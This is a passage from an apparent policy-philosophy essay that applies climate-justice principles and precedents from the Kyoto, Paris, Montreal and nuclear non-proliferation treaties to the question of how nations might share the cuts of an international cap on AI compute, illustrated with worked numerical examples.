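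Nayebi also points out that the same technical progress can end up as private profit, lower prices or public benefit, depending on taxes, ownership and competition. If several labs compete hard, prices fall and part of the gain moves from their owners to their users. Users' gains are much harder to count than owners' profits. A student who gets free algebra help from a chatbot may benefit a lot, but that benefit doesn't appear in any company's accounts. If a billion users each gained only $100 a year more than they paid, the total would be $100 billion.

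### Dividing the burden by benefit

In the example of a cap that cuts the world's compute from 100 units to 60, country A starts with 70 units, B with 15 and all the others together with 15. Suppose A has received 60% of the benefits of frontier AI, B 10% and the others 30%, mostly as users. If the cut is divided in proportion to these benefits, they give up 24, 4 and 12 units, which leaves A with 46, B with 11 and the others with 3. A's share of the total rises from 70% to 77%. The others lose 80% of their compute, while A loses 34%.

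The table compares this with three other ways of counting, all with invented numbers.

| Benefits counted | Split between A, B and others | A | B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gains | 60%, 10%, 30% | 46 | 11 | 3 |
| Money gains only | 80%, 10%, 10% | 38 | 11 | 11 |
| All gains, after A's labs cut their prices | 50%, 10%, 40% | 50 | 11 | −1 |
| All gains, with the others exempt | 86%, 14%, 0% | 35.7 | 9.3 | 15 |

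If A's labs charged less for their services abroad, the other countries would gain more, and the rule would perversely take more compute from them than they have. A's allowance would rise by 4 units. A country could keep its chips by refusing the cheap services, but its people would then lose something useful.

Paying in money doesn't help, because countries that mainly use AI would be compensating the countries that built it. If every country cut its compute by 40% and they settled the difference at $1 billion a unit, the others would owe A $4 billion and B $2 billion.

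Counting only financial gains avoids the worst of this and lowers A's share to 63%, but it leaves out benefits that matter to people, such as better medical advice. Exempting people who can't afford to pay is easier to defend. In the example, the others have 80% of the world's people and A has 5%, so the average gain per person is 32 times larger in A. Baatz would stop charging beneficiaries when paying would push them below a sufficient standard of living, and Page's 2012 version also protects people from great hardship. If all the other countries qualified, they would keep their 15 units and A's share would fall to 60%. But the exemption would then largely determine the shares, and it depends on what people can afford rather than on what they gained.

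### Credit for benefits to others

Developers might say they deserve credit for all these benefits. In *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021) make a similar argument about climate change. Warming harms far more people than it helps, but a study they cite predicts that Canada and Russia could gain overall by 2060. Mintz-Woo and Leroux argue that people who gain by luck owe those gains to the emitters, provided the emitters have first compensated everyone they harmed. They call this principle "Polluter Pays, Then Receives".

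They divide each winner's gain into two parts:

total gain = [π(a, C′) − π(a, C)] + [π(a′, C′) − π(a, C′)]

Here π is profit, C and C′ are the old and new climates, and a and a′ are what the winner does in each. The first bracket is the passive gain, which the winner would have received without changing anything. The second is the active gain from responding to the new conditions. Only the passive gain is eligible for transfer, because winners have earned the active gain and need it as an incentive.

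The formula also works if C′ is a world with frontier AI. Suppose a power company used to earn $100 million a year. Data centres push up the price of electricity, so it would now earn $130 million without doing anything differently. It also starts a new business cooling data centres and earns $150 million in total. Its passive gain is $30 million and its active gain is $20 million. If the AI developers had paid for the danger they created, the company would owe them up to $30 million.

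Most of AI's benefits wouldn't earn developers this kind of credit. Mintz-Woo and Leroux are concerned with side effects on third parties, and a paying customer has already rewarded the developer through the price. A company that uses AI to launch new products has gained through its own activity, and it may keep that gain. People who use a free chatbot are a harder case, because they pay nothing but still have to do something to benefit.

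The labs also can't claim credit for benefits to others until they have paid for precautions against the danger. Suppose A's labs owe $30 billion for precautions, and other people have made passive gains of $5 billion from the labs' work. If the labs pay the $30 billion, they receive the $5 billion and are $25 billion poorer. If they refuse, they receive nothing, and the $5 billion goes to the people left with the cost.

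Mintz-Woo and Leroux justify this order partly by its effect on incentives. When an activity does more harm than good to third parties, rewarding the good without charging for the harm encourages even more of the activity. They accept that this argument fails if the good is much larger than the harm. Many AI developers would say this is true of AI, but that depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. The scheme also assumes the activity was permissible. If building frontier AI was wrong, it is hard to see why anyone should reward the developers for its good side effects.

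The distinction between active and passive gains is useful even without the credit. A company that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities makes money only because the danger exists, and a simple beneficiary-pays rule might take all its profits. Mintz-Woo and Leroux make the same objection about firms that help people cope with heat. Passive gains from the cap itself, such as free permits, are a better target. Auctioning the permits instead would recover the money without anyone having to measure what users gained from AI.

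## Asking those who can afford it to pay

Under the ability-to-pay principle, nobody has to work out who built dangerous AI systems or who profited from them. A wealthy oil state with no AI industry would help pay for a compute cap because it can afford to. Caney uses a version of this principle for the "Remainder", the part of the costs of climate change that those who contributed to it can't or shouldn't cover.

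### Why the innocent rich might owe something

The rich can complain that it is unfair to charge them for a problem they didn't cause. Caney replies that every way of dealing with the Remainder burdens innocent people. If the rich don't pay, either the poor pay, or nobody does and the victims of climate change bear the damage. The rich have the weakest complaint, because they can pay without giving up anything important.

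People already accept some duties to help with problems they didn't cause. If someone next to you falls ill and you can help, you should, even though you didn't make them ill. Caney suspects that people who resist such duties are mostly afraid of having to give up too much, and he would limit what anyone has to give.

This argument is much weaker when a contributor can pay. If a rich driver knocks down a garden wall, making the driver pay for repairs doesn't burden anyone innocent. Most contributors to frontier AI risk are still in business and several are very rich, so AI's Remainder would probably be smaller than the climate's. It would include the contributions of bankrupt labs, of early researchers who couldn't have known the danger, and of anyone too poor to pay.

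The principle has a practical advantage. Governments can divide the cost of a sea wall knowing only what it costs and who is rich, without working out who caused the sea to rise. Caney notes that this advantage disappears for cutting emissions, because somebody still has to know which activities do the damage. Similarly, governments could divide the cost of AI inspections without measuring any lab's contribution to the risk, but they would still have to understand the danger to decide how low to set the cap.

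Caney argues against leaving the bill to future generations, though the principle might seem to favour this because they will probably be richer than people today. He says that waiting would cost much more, and that it is wrong to let people suffer harm now in the hope of compensating them later. His argument is even stronger for AI, because although AI may make people far richer, a catastrophe could kill them before they pay for precautions against it.

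### Letting the guilty off

In its simplest form, the principle treats careful and reckless rich states alike. Page compares Australia and Germany. In 2006 average income was about $35,500 in Australia and $32,300 in Germany, so each Australian would owe slightly more. But from 1900 to 2004 Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every person living there in 2007, compared with about 580 in Australia.

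Caney therefore revises the principle so that rich people owe more if their wealth came about unjustly. If two people are equally rich, but one made her fortune through excessive emissions and the other made hers justly, both can object that taxing them would slow economic growth or restrict their freedom. The second has a stronger case for keeping her money because she can add that she came by it justly.

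At first this revision covers only wealth that came from endangering the climate. But the wealth of slave traders' heirs didn't come about justly either, so Caney extends the revision to every kind of injustice. This has an odd result for AI, because a state that kept selling oil long after it understood climate change might owe more for AI safety than an equally rich state that makes watches, although neither has an AI industry. Caney would let people put their payments towards the injustice they gained from, so the oil state could ask to spend its money on the climate instead.

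Caney doesn't say how much more the unjustly rich should pay. Page also asks why, if history matters this much, contribution to the problem shouldn't replace ability to pay altogether. Defenders of the simple ability-to-pay principle could instead say that equally rich states owe the same whatever they did, but Page finds that absurd.

### Whether anyone needs a minimum of compute

If people should pay what they can afford, somebody has to decide what they need to keep. Shue did this for emissions in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), where he argued against cutting emissions wherever it is cheapest. It might be cheap to stop a poor family from growing rice, which releases methane, but the family needs the food. Rich people could fly less without losing anything essential.

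Emissions count as subsistence emissions if they meet a vital need that can't reasonably be met with fewer emissions. According to *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, the distinction between subsistence and other emissions was originally a response to cap-and-trade, which could have priced people out of energy if they could afford only fossil fuels.

Under a compute cap with tradable permits, permits would become scarce and expensive, and a hospital in a poor country might be outbid by a company that wants compute to choose advertisements. Many countries would start with almost no compute. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and China, which leaves 18% for nearly four-fifths of the world's people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, describe a "Compute North", which has the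 advanced chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South", which has to rent them. Even the model developers just behind the leaders, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are in rich countries.

It isn't clear that anybody's vital needs depend on AI yet. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that human rights can support a claim to a technology when people need it for things like health, food or education. They think most current uses of AI don't meet this condition, though some, such as forecasting extreme weather, may. This could change, because what people need for a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of their time. Any such claim ends once people's basic needs are met.

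Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also make arguments that don't have this limit. For example, they think it is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born, and they see sharing the benefits of technology as one way to reduce this unfairness. They conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies.

But people can have a claim to benefit from AI without having a claim to own chips. A clinic that uses AI to read X-rays needs the results, and a data centre abroad can supply them. Two billion people lack internet access, so for many of them a connection would be more useful than a compute permit. No clinic needs to train a frontier model, so if there is a counterpart to subsistence emissions, it is probably a modest amount of compute for running existing models.

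Some countries might still need part of that compute at home. A foreign company can raise its prices, and a foreign government can cut off access, as American export controls on chips show. This matters more if hospitals or emergency services come to depend on AI. A treaty could reserve some permits for essential services. Or it could require the leading states to supply compute for those services at a fixed price, and give countries their own permits if the leading states stopped supplying it.

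A cap could leave everyone a minimum amount of compute, called a compute floor, and still charge those who use it. Feinberg's hiker was right to burn the furniture in the cabin but still owed the owner for it. A rich country could likewise keep its hospitals' compute and pay for it in money. A country that could pay only by closing clinics should keep the compute and owe nothing.

### What "ability" means

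Page distinguishes two kinds of ability. Absolute wealth is how much a state has. Effective wealth also depends on how easily the state can act, given things like its technology, resources and political stability. If two equally rich states had to give up the same amount of compute, one that uses its chips to recommend videos could do so more easily than one that uses them to design medicines.

Other writers use other measures. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) lists responsibility, a country's standard of living and its opportunity to reduce emissions as separate criteria. Moellendorf (2020) measures a state's ability to pay by its human development, because the right to sustainable development is important.

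The choice makes a huge difference to a compute cap. In the example used earlier, country A holds 70 units of compute, B holds 15 and all the others together hold 15, and together they have to give up 40. Suppose A has 26% of the world's income, B 17% and the others 57%. If they divide the cut in proportion to income, A gives up 10.4 units, B 6.8 and the others 22.8. But the others have only 15. Even if they scrapped every chip they own, they would have to pay A and B to switch off the remaining 7.8 units, for $7.8 billion at $1 billion a unit.

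Total income is a poor measure of what people can afford. The others have 80% of the world's people and A has 5%, so the average person in A earns over seven times as much. *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007) deals with this by counting only income above a "development threshold". It argues that poverty's worst effects, such as malnutrition and high infant mortality, start to disappear at about $16 a day, or $6,000 a year, and sets the threshold 50% higher, at $9,000.

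The threshold applies to individuals, so it exempts poor people in rich countries but not rich people in poor countries. Baer and colleagues give the example of the Indian billionaire Mukesh Ambani, who was building a 60-storey home in Mumbai for an estimated half a billion dollars. They think it would be absurd to leave his wealth out of India's ability to pay, and equally absurd to include the small incomes of peasants.

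In the example, suppose everyone earns their country's average income and the threshold is half the world average. A then has 47% of the income above the threshold, B has 19% and the others have 34%. If the threshold is the full world average, A has 91%, B has 9% and the others have none. The $9,000 threshold was slightly above the world average at the time, so a threshold at the world average isn't an extreme assumption.

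Negotiators could also measure a party's ability to bear cuts by its spare compute. Suppose each of the three parties has a floor of 10 units. A has 60 units above the floor, and B and the others have 5 each. Dividing the cut in these proportions leaves A with about 36 units and B and the others with about 12 each. But this floor gives A far more compute per person than it gives B or the others. If the others keep the 10-unit floor, and A and B get floors with the same amount per person as the others, A ends up with about 38 units.

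| How the 40-unit cut is divided | A | B | Others | A's share of the 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution (75%, 20%, 5%) | 40 | 7 | 13 | 67% |
| By total income | 59.6 | 8.2 | −7.8 | 99% |
| By income above half the world average | 51.2 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 85% |
| By income above the world average | 33.5 | 11.5 | 15 | 56% |
| By compute above 10 units for each party | 35.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 60% |
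| By compute above an equal floor per person | 38.3 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 64% |

If ability to pay is measured in spare compute, A gets a smaller share than under the contributor-pays principle, and nobody has to show that A did anything wrong. This is probably the easiest way to give the leader a smaller share. But spare compute is a less convincing measure of what A can afford. A may have borrowed heavily to buy its chips, while an oil state with a huge investment fund and no data centres would give up nothing. It makes sense to use spare compute to measure who can give up compute, and income above a threshold to measure who can pay money.

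### Combining the principles

Caney argues that contributors should pay first and the rich should cover the rest. When he applies this to emission quotas, he gives people who recently emitted too much less than an equal share, and he gives the poor a stronger claim to emit than the rich. He would also give the rich less because they have to cover other people's emissions.

Caney's argument is close to the one for smaller shares of a compute cap, since he moves directly from a duty to pay to a smaller quota. But he starts from the premises that people have equal claims to emit and that some have exceeded a fair amount, and neither is easy to establish for compute. He also says taxes could put the same principles into practice, so a smaller quota is only one way for people to pay what they owe.

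Page uses ability to pay to set the exemptions, contribution to set the shares, and past benefits to set the adjustments. This combination borrows from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who separated the questions of why a society should punish at all, whom it may punish and how severely. Page estimates past benefits from the value of things like buildings and machinery, which in 1994 was $62,000 per person in North America, compared with a global median of $12,000.

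If all the other countries in the example were exempt, A and B would divide the 40-unit cut in the ratio 75 to 20. A would keep 38.4 units, B 6.6 and the others 15, which gives A 64% of the total before any adjustment for benefits. Exempting all the others is generous, because Page's exemption covers only the poorest states and some of the others are bound to be rich.

Baer and colleagues combine responsibility and ability in a single number. The second edition of their framework, published by Greenhouse Development Rights (2009), uses this formula:

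RCI = a × C + b × R

The Responsibility and Capacity Indicator (RCI) gives a country's share of the global burden. C is the country's share of the world's income above the threshold, which the second edition lowered to $7,500. R is its share of responsibility, measured by past emissions, excluding those from consumption below the threshold. The weights a and b add up to 1, and the authors set both at 0.5.

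A country's index changes over time. Greenhouse Development Rights calculated that China's share of the burden would rise from 5.5% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2030. The Climate Equity Reference Project has continued this approach and calculates an index for each country and year. An index for AI would also need frequent updates, because compute grows much faster than emissions.

In the example, with the threshold at half the world average and contributions of 75%, 20% and 5%, A's index is:

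0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 75% = 61%

B and the others each have an index of 19.5%. A gives up 24.4 of the 40 units and keeps 45.6, while B and the others keep 7.2 each. A's share of the total rises from 70% to 76% because its share of the burden is smaller than its share of the world's compute. With this threshold, A's share would fall only if responsibility were weighted above about 0.82. If the threshold were the full world average, A's share would fall to 61% even with equal weights.

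Page objects that fixed weights give definite answers without any explanation of why those weights are right. Baer and colleagues accept that their numbers are partly arbitrary but say this is true of any attempt to turn ethical principles into measurements. That reply is fair when every reasonable choice gives similar results, but in the AI example, the choice of threshold decides whether the leader's share goes up or down.

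### Three cases where the principles disagree

A rich state with no frontier lab owes nothing under the contributor-pays principle, unless it financed labs elsewhere. Under the beneficiary-pays principle it owes something if, say, its investment fund made money from chip companies. Under the ability-to-pay principle it owes a lot. If it had 3% of the world's income above the threshold and inspections cost $2 billion a year, it would owe $60 million a year. That seems reasonable, since the inspections protect its own people too. Reducing its share of compute would be harder to justify, because it has hardly any and the cut would mainly stop it from ever building an industry.

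A middle-income state with strong labs is in the opposite position, since it contributed a lot to the risk but is less able to bear a cut. Country B, for instance, would lose 8 of its 15 units if the cut were divided according to contribution, but only 3.5 if it were divided according to income above the world average. Climate change presents the same conflict. Mittiga reports that six of the ten largest emitters in 2012 were developing states, and that many such states claim a "right to grow" when others ask them to do more.

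This claim is weaker for frontier AI. Cutting a poor country's emissions may leave people without heating or work, whereas cancelling a training run mostly hurts a company and its investors. B's labs and their investors may be as rich as their American counterparts, so its government could charge the labs without cutting spending on schools. B could still argue that it needs AI to develop. That is a good reason to guarantee its people access to AI services, but a poor reason to let its labs train dangerous systems.

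The hardest case is a small company with a dangerous model. Suppose a company with 20 employees, little money and no profits releases the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. It owes a great deal under the contributor-pays principle and almost nothing under the other two. Caney applies his principles to companies as well as states, but his exemption for the poor protects people from hardship and gives a company no right to survive. So the company should pay what it can, even if that bankrupts it.

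Somebody else then has to pay the rest. If the rich always pay it, large companies could set up small ones to do their most dangerous work and leave other people to pay for the harm. Charging the small company's owners and investors first would prevent some of this. Neither a fine nor a smaller share of compute can undo a model's release, so regulators would need to check dangerous models before they are released, however small the developer.

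### Whether the principles agree in practice

Shue argued in 2015 that philosophers make too much of these disagreements. The states that contributed most to climate change also tend to be those that benefited most and can best afford to pay, because burning fossil fuels made many of them rich. Shue compares people in these states to someone who inherits an estate and must pay its debts before taking the assets.

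Caney objected that the principles compete, because only one of them depends on who created the problem. Shue replied that people can put one principle first without rejecting the other. A state that ranks very high on every measure should start acting now, and governments can work out the exact shares later.

The principles lead to fairly similar conclusions about the United States, which is rich and has most of the compute and the largest AI companies. Their conclusions differ more for China, which has strong labs but a much lower average income. They also differ for some companies. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have probably contributed more to frontier AI risk than Oracle has, although Oracle owns many more chips.

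Even where the principles assign the burden to the same parties, they do so for a different reason than in the climate case. Industrial countries became rich largely by burning fossil fuels, whereas the United States and Google were already rich before frontier AI existed and used their wealth to buy the chips. Little of their ability to pay comes from creating the danger, so Shue's comparison with an inherited debt doesn't fit them well. The overlap is also less stable, because a company in a poorer country can catch up by copying the leaders' methods, as DeepSeek did with far less compute than they use.

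Shue's practical conclusion still applies. The United States and its leading labs could start paying for inspections and safety research today, and a later treaty could give them credit for it. But that conclusion doesn't settle how to divide a cap. In the example, A's allowance ranges from 33.5 to 59.6 units depending on how negotiators measure ability to pay. They could agree that A should pay first and still disagree about who gets more than two-fifths of the world's compute.

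## How treaties have treated those who caused the problem

Governments have tried asking more of the states that did most to cause a shared problem, with mixed results in three climate treaties and much more success in an earlier treaty on the ozone layer. The treaty on nuclear weapons did the opposite and let the states that had built the weapons keep them. These precedents are good evidence of what powerful states will sign, but they can't settle what would be fair for a compute cap.

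### The climate convention's two lists

In the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, states accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every state has to act but some have to do more. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained the rules in a July 2025 opinion. Every party has to count its emissions and plan how to limit them. Industrialised states, listed in the convention's first annex, also have to adopt policies that limit emissions, aiming to return them to 1990 levels. The states on a shorter list, in the second annex, have to help developing countries with money and technology.

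The shorter list leaves out Russia and other former communist states, which had emitted a lot but whose economies were collapsing. The convention therefore took account of both contribution and ability to pay. It didn't assign weights to the two, which Baer and colleagues later did, or measure any state's contribution. Every state outside the first annex counted as developing. The U.S. Senate put their number at 129, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea.

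### Kyoto and the American refusal

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set numerical emissions targets for industrialised states but none for developing countries. Thirty-seven states and the European Union had to cut their emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Bargaining shaped the individual targets more than any measure of contribution to warming did. The United States agreed to a 7% cut, Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more. Britain's target was a 12.5% cut. Brazil's proposed formula, which was based on contribution to warming and set a deeper cut for the whole group, would have required Britain to cut 63%.

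A compute treaty that copied Kyoto would greatly reduce the leader's share. In the earlier example of a cut from 100 units of compute to 60, country A holds 70 units, B holds 15, and the others together hold 15. If only A had to cut, it would keep 30 units, and its share would fall from 70% to 50%. But nothing would stop B and the others from buying more chips. If they doubled their compute, the world would have 90 units, 30 more than the cap allows.

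The U.S. Senate made a similar objection before the Kyoto talks began. It resolved that the United States should not sign any agreement limiting industrialised states' emissions unless developing countries took on new commitments in the same period. The Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 votes in favour and none against. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, would not ask the Senate to approve it until developing countries also made commitments.

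Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, rejected the Kyoto Protocol. In his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, Bush (2001) objected that it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the American economy. He cited the Senate's vote as proof of a consensus that the protocol was unfair. In a speech that year, Bush (2001) accepted that the United States had a responsibility to reduce its emissions, which were almost 20% of the world's, but complained that China, the second-largest emitter, had no target.

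Indians found this outrageous. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Look who's talking!* replied that the "population centres" Bush had named contributed very little to the problem. That was hard to defend for China's total emissions but reasonable for its emissions per person, which were still about a quarter of the American figure in 2006. Both sides appealed to fairness but disagreed about whether to compare emissions by country or by person.

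The American refusal also gave other states more power over the treaty. Kyoto could take effect only if the industrialised states that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%, so once the United States refused, Russia could block the treaty by refusing too. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, after Russia had ratified it.

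Most states that stayed in met their first targets, partly because emissions in eastern Europe had fallen along with its economies. But by 2006, two years before the first target period began, China was emitting more than the United States. Governments agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that created it only came into force on the period's last day. They have not agreed on a third period.

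### Paris and targets that states choose themselves

At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India led the case for treating developed and developing countries differently. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that developing countries needed room to grow, and that rich countries should make ambitious cuts because of their past emissions and because they had the most room to cut. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, think India's pressure made a big difference to the final text. The Paris Agreement repeats the principle of differentiated responsibilities. It says that developed countries should take the lead with cuts across their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

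The Paris Agreement's wording is looser than Kyoto's in two ways. It says "should" because American negotiators objected to "shall", which would have created a binding duty that might have needed the Senate's approval. It also says that states' responsibilities depend on "different national circumstances". The International Court of Justice takes this to mean that a state's status as developed or developing can change, so China doesn't have the permanent exemption that Bush complained about. Every state, rich or poor, has to submit a new target every five years, but each sets its own.

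Nearly every state joined on these terms. But the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the targets states have chosen fall well short of what the agreement's temperature goal requires.

Self-chosen targets would be a bigger problem for a compute cap, because a cap is a fixed total. If A, B and the others each offered to give up 10%, they would still have 90 units when the limit was 60. Somebody would then have to decide who gives up the other 30, the dispute that the Paris method avoids.

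### The ozone treaty's grace period and fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrialised countries had produced and used most of these chemicals. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. Governments later tightened the limits, requiring industrialised countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

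China and India at first stayed out of the treaty because they expected to need millions of refrigerators. In 1990 governments therefore agreed that industrialised countries would pay into a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, every UN member state has joined the treaty, and the world has almost stopped producing the chemicals it first covered.

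The Montreal Protocol's fund is the clearest case of those who caused a problem paying more, but the treaty doesn't divide the bill by how much damage each country caused. Industrialised countries' past use of CFCs helps explain why they pay into the fund at all. Their shares are based on ability to pay, using the scale that sets their UN dues, which depends mostly on national income.

The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, although the treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries would have failed the test that senators set for Kyoto nine years later. So American senators don't reject every treaty that asks more of rich countries. But the two treaties had very different costs, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while Kyoto would have affected most of the economy. A strict compute cap would be closer to Kyoto for the leading AI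 companies, because they have no substitute for compute.

A grace period for compute would also revive the argument about China. If countries with less compute per person than the world average could delay their cuts, China could keep expanding while the United States cut back. Measured by the AI compute added since 2022, China has a little over half the average per person, and the United States has about 18 times the average. American senators would presumably object, as they did to Kyoto. Negotiators could deny the grace period to any country that trains frontier models, however little compute it has per person, and keep it for countries such as Kenya.

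### The nuclear treaty's privilege for early builders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 favours the states that created the danger. A state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and may keep its weapons for the time being. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

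The bargain has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. About 190 states have joined, and only four countries besides the five are known or believed to have the weapons today: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The five have been much slower to keep their side of the bargain. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed, and the treaty sets no deadline for doing so. Abungu and colleagues describe the original treaty as biased towards the nuclear-armed states, and report that states outside the Cold War alliances used its review conferences to push for a more equal balance.

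A similar rule for compute would raise the leader's share. If the others gave up all 15 of their units, and A and B split the remaining cut of 25 units in proportion to what they held, A would keep about 49 of the 60 units left, or 82%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes, a milder privilege of the same kind.

The 1967 cut-off date is worth copying even in a fairer treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Without a fixed date, any state could have gained that status by building a bomb. Similarly, without a fixed date for a compute cap, companies could gain a larger allowance by buying chips while governments negotiate.

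### The court's opinion on who should pay

UNRIC's *Climate* reports that the International Court of Justice gave its climate opinion unanimously on 23 July 2025. Such opinions don't bind states, but they carry a lot of weight with other courts and in negotiations.

The court calls differentiated responsibility a core guiding principle of the climate treaties. It says states should share the burdens equitably, taking account of past and current emissions as well as present capabilities and circumstances. It describes a range from the most developed states, which have emitted a great deal and have the means to make large cuts, to the least developed, which have emitted little and can do little. Some states in between have developed quickly since 1992 and now emit a lot. The principle doesn't create new duties by itself, but it affects how judges interpret treaties and other environmental law.

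The court is much more reserved about "polluter pays". States endorsed the idea in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and many have used it in national laws, mostly to make companies strictly liable for particular hazardous activities. But none of the climate treaties includes it, and the court finds that states haven't accepted it as a rule that applies between them without a treaty. The court therefore doesn't count it as part of the law on climate change, though it leaves open whether strict liability for hazardous acts is developing in international law.

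The opinion concerns the climate, and reading it as a ruling on AI would be a stretch. If the court took the same view of AI, the United States and China would not automatically owe anything for contributing most to frontier AI risk. States could still write such an obligation into a compute treaty and could make AI companies strictly liable under their own laws. A court's view of existing law also doesn't decide what is fair, so the contributor-pays principle could be right even if no court would enforce it.

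### What states and researchers want for AI

The language of the climate treaties has started to appear in proposals for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism" and cites the climate convention as a model. The conference is based in Beijing, and contributors to the report include Alibaba, Tencent, and academics from Britain and Germany. The mechanism would divide responsibilities according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and ability to govern AI. The most advanced developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would have a right to supervise this work.

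Past contribution isn't on that list, so the proposal is closer to the ability-to-pay principle than to the contributor-pays principle. It also leaves unclear which group China would be in. China should probably do less than the United States if judged by its average income, but nearly as much if judged by its technology.

The World Internet Conference also wants all countries to have an equal right to develop and use AI, as China's government did in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. If that right meant equal shares of a compute cap, China would get about 17% if shares were equal per person, which is more than it has now, but only about half of one percent, the same as Luxembourg, if they were equal per state. The claim is probably aimed at American export controls, which the conference's report criticises at length, and has little to do with dividing a cap. Under those controls,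 the country with the most compute restricts how much a rival with far less can buy, which is roughly the reverse of the contributor-pays principle.

The conference is mainly concerned with access for countries with little AI industry. It reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and that AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries, relative to income. It proposes development funds, shared technology, and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building their own capacity. These measures would make poorer countries better off without necessarily giving anyone a smaller share of compute.

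Abungu and colleagues argue on safety grounds that countries such as India and Singapore should take part in negotiations from the start. They say these countries could affect whether anyone builds catastrophically dangerous AI, because they could host large data centres or modify powerful models whose weights others have released. If their governments came to see highly capable AI as essential for development, they might relax their own rules and oppose strict international ones. The researchers also warn that countries that have to fight for a say will become suspicious, and that the result could be "weak global buy-in". This argument supports giving more countries a voice, and it would hold even if the leading AI countries kept their present shares.

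The American government hasn't proposed dividing compute. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order asks for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release, and it rejects mandatory licensing. A bipartisan draft bill from two members of Congress would use a compute threshold to decide which models to regulate.

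According to the same piece, governments increasingly agree on the dangers, chiefly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that escape control. Chinese and South Korean rules already single out models trained with around 10^26 FLOP. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Governments can agree on these things more easily than on a compute cap because the same threshold can apply to everyone, and nobody has to say who caused the danger or who should have less compute.

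### The states that can sink the treaty

The contributor-pays principle would put the largest burden on the United States and China, and a compute cap can't work without them. In the example, the world has to get down to 60 units and A alone has 70. If A refuses to join, the world would still be over the limit even if B and the others scrapped every chip they own. No single state had that much power over the climate treaties. Kyoto took effect without the United States, although it achieved less.

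The ozone treaty pressed countries to join by restricting trade with non-members in the chemicals it covered. Under a compute cap, similar restrictions on chips would work against most countries, which have to import them, but much less well against the United States, home to Nvidia and the other main chip designers. If the United States refused to join, Taiwan could in theory stop supplying it with chips, and the Netherlands could stop supplying the machines that print them. But both rely on the United States for their security and are unlikely to try.

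China and the United States would also have to agree with each other. The reviewer who saw no natural compromise between them on Plan A's limits for robots expects those limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The reviewer worries that this could delay the whole plan, and suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and returning to them a year or two later.

Negotiators can't postpone the question of compute in this way, because a cap on compute is the main agreement. They might look for a simple answer that both sides would see as reasonable, such as equal limits for the two powers. American and Soviet negotiators often settled on equal ceilings for nuclear weapons, but their arsenals were roughly similar in size by then. If A and B divided 51 of the 60 units equally, A would fall from 70 units to 25.5, while B could grow from 15 to 25.5. B would welcome this, but A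 would question why a safety treaty allowed its rival to expand.

The reviewer doesn't find the arguments against an AI deal obviously stronger than those against limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, but worries about how long the nuclear deal took. The United States first proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later.

But the leader's power to refuse is limited because the leader also faces the danger. Suppose the cap is worth $50 billion to A because it makes a catastrophe less likely, and each unit A gives up costs it $1 billion. A is better off with any treaty that takes fewer than 50 units from it. It would sign if every country cut by the same percentage (leaving A with 42 units), if countries cut in proportion to the risk they had contributed and A had contributed 75% (40 units), or if A alone had to cut (30 units).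 It would refuse equal amounts per person, which would leave it with only 3 units.

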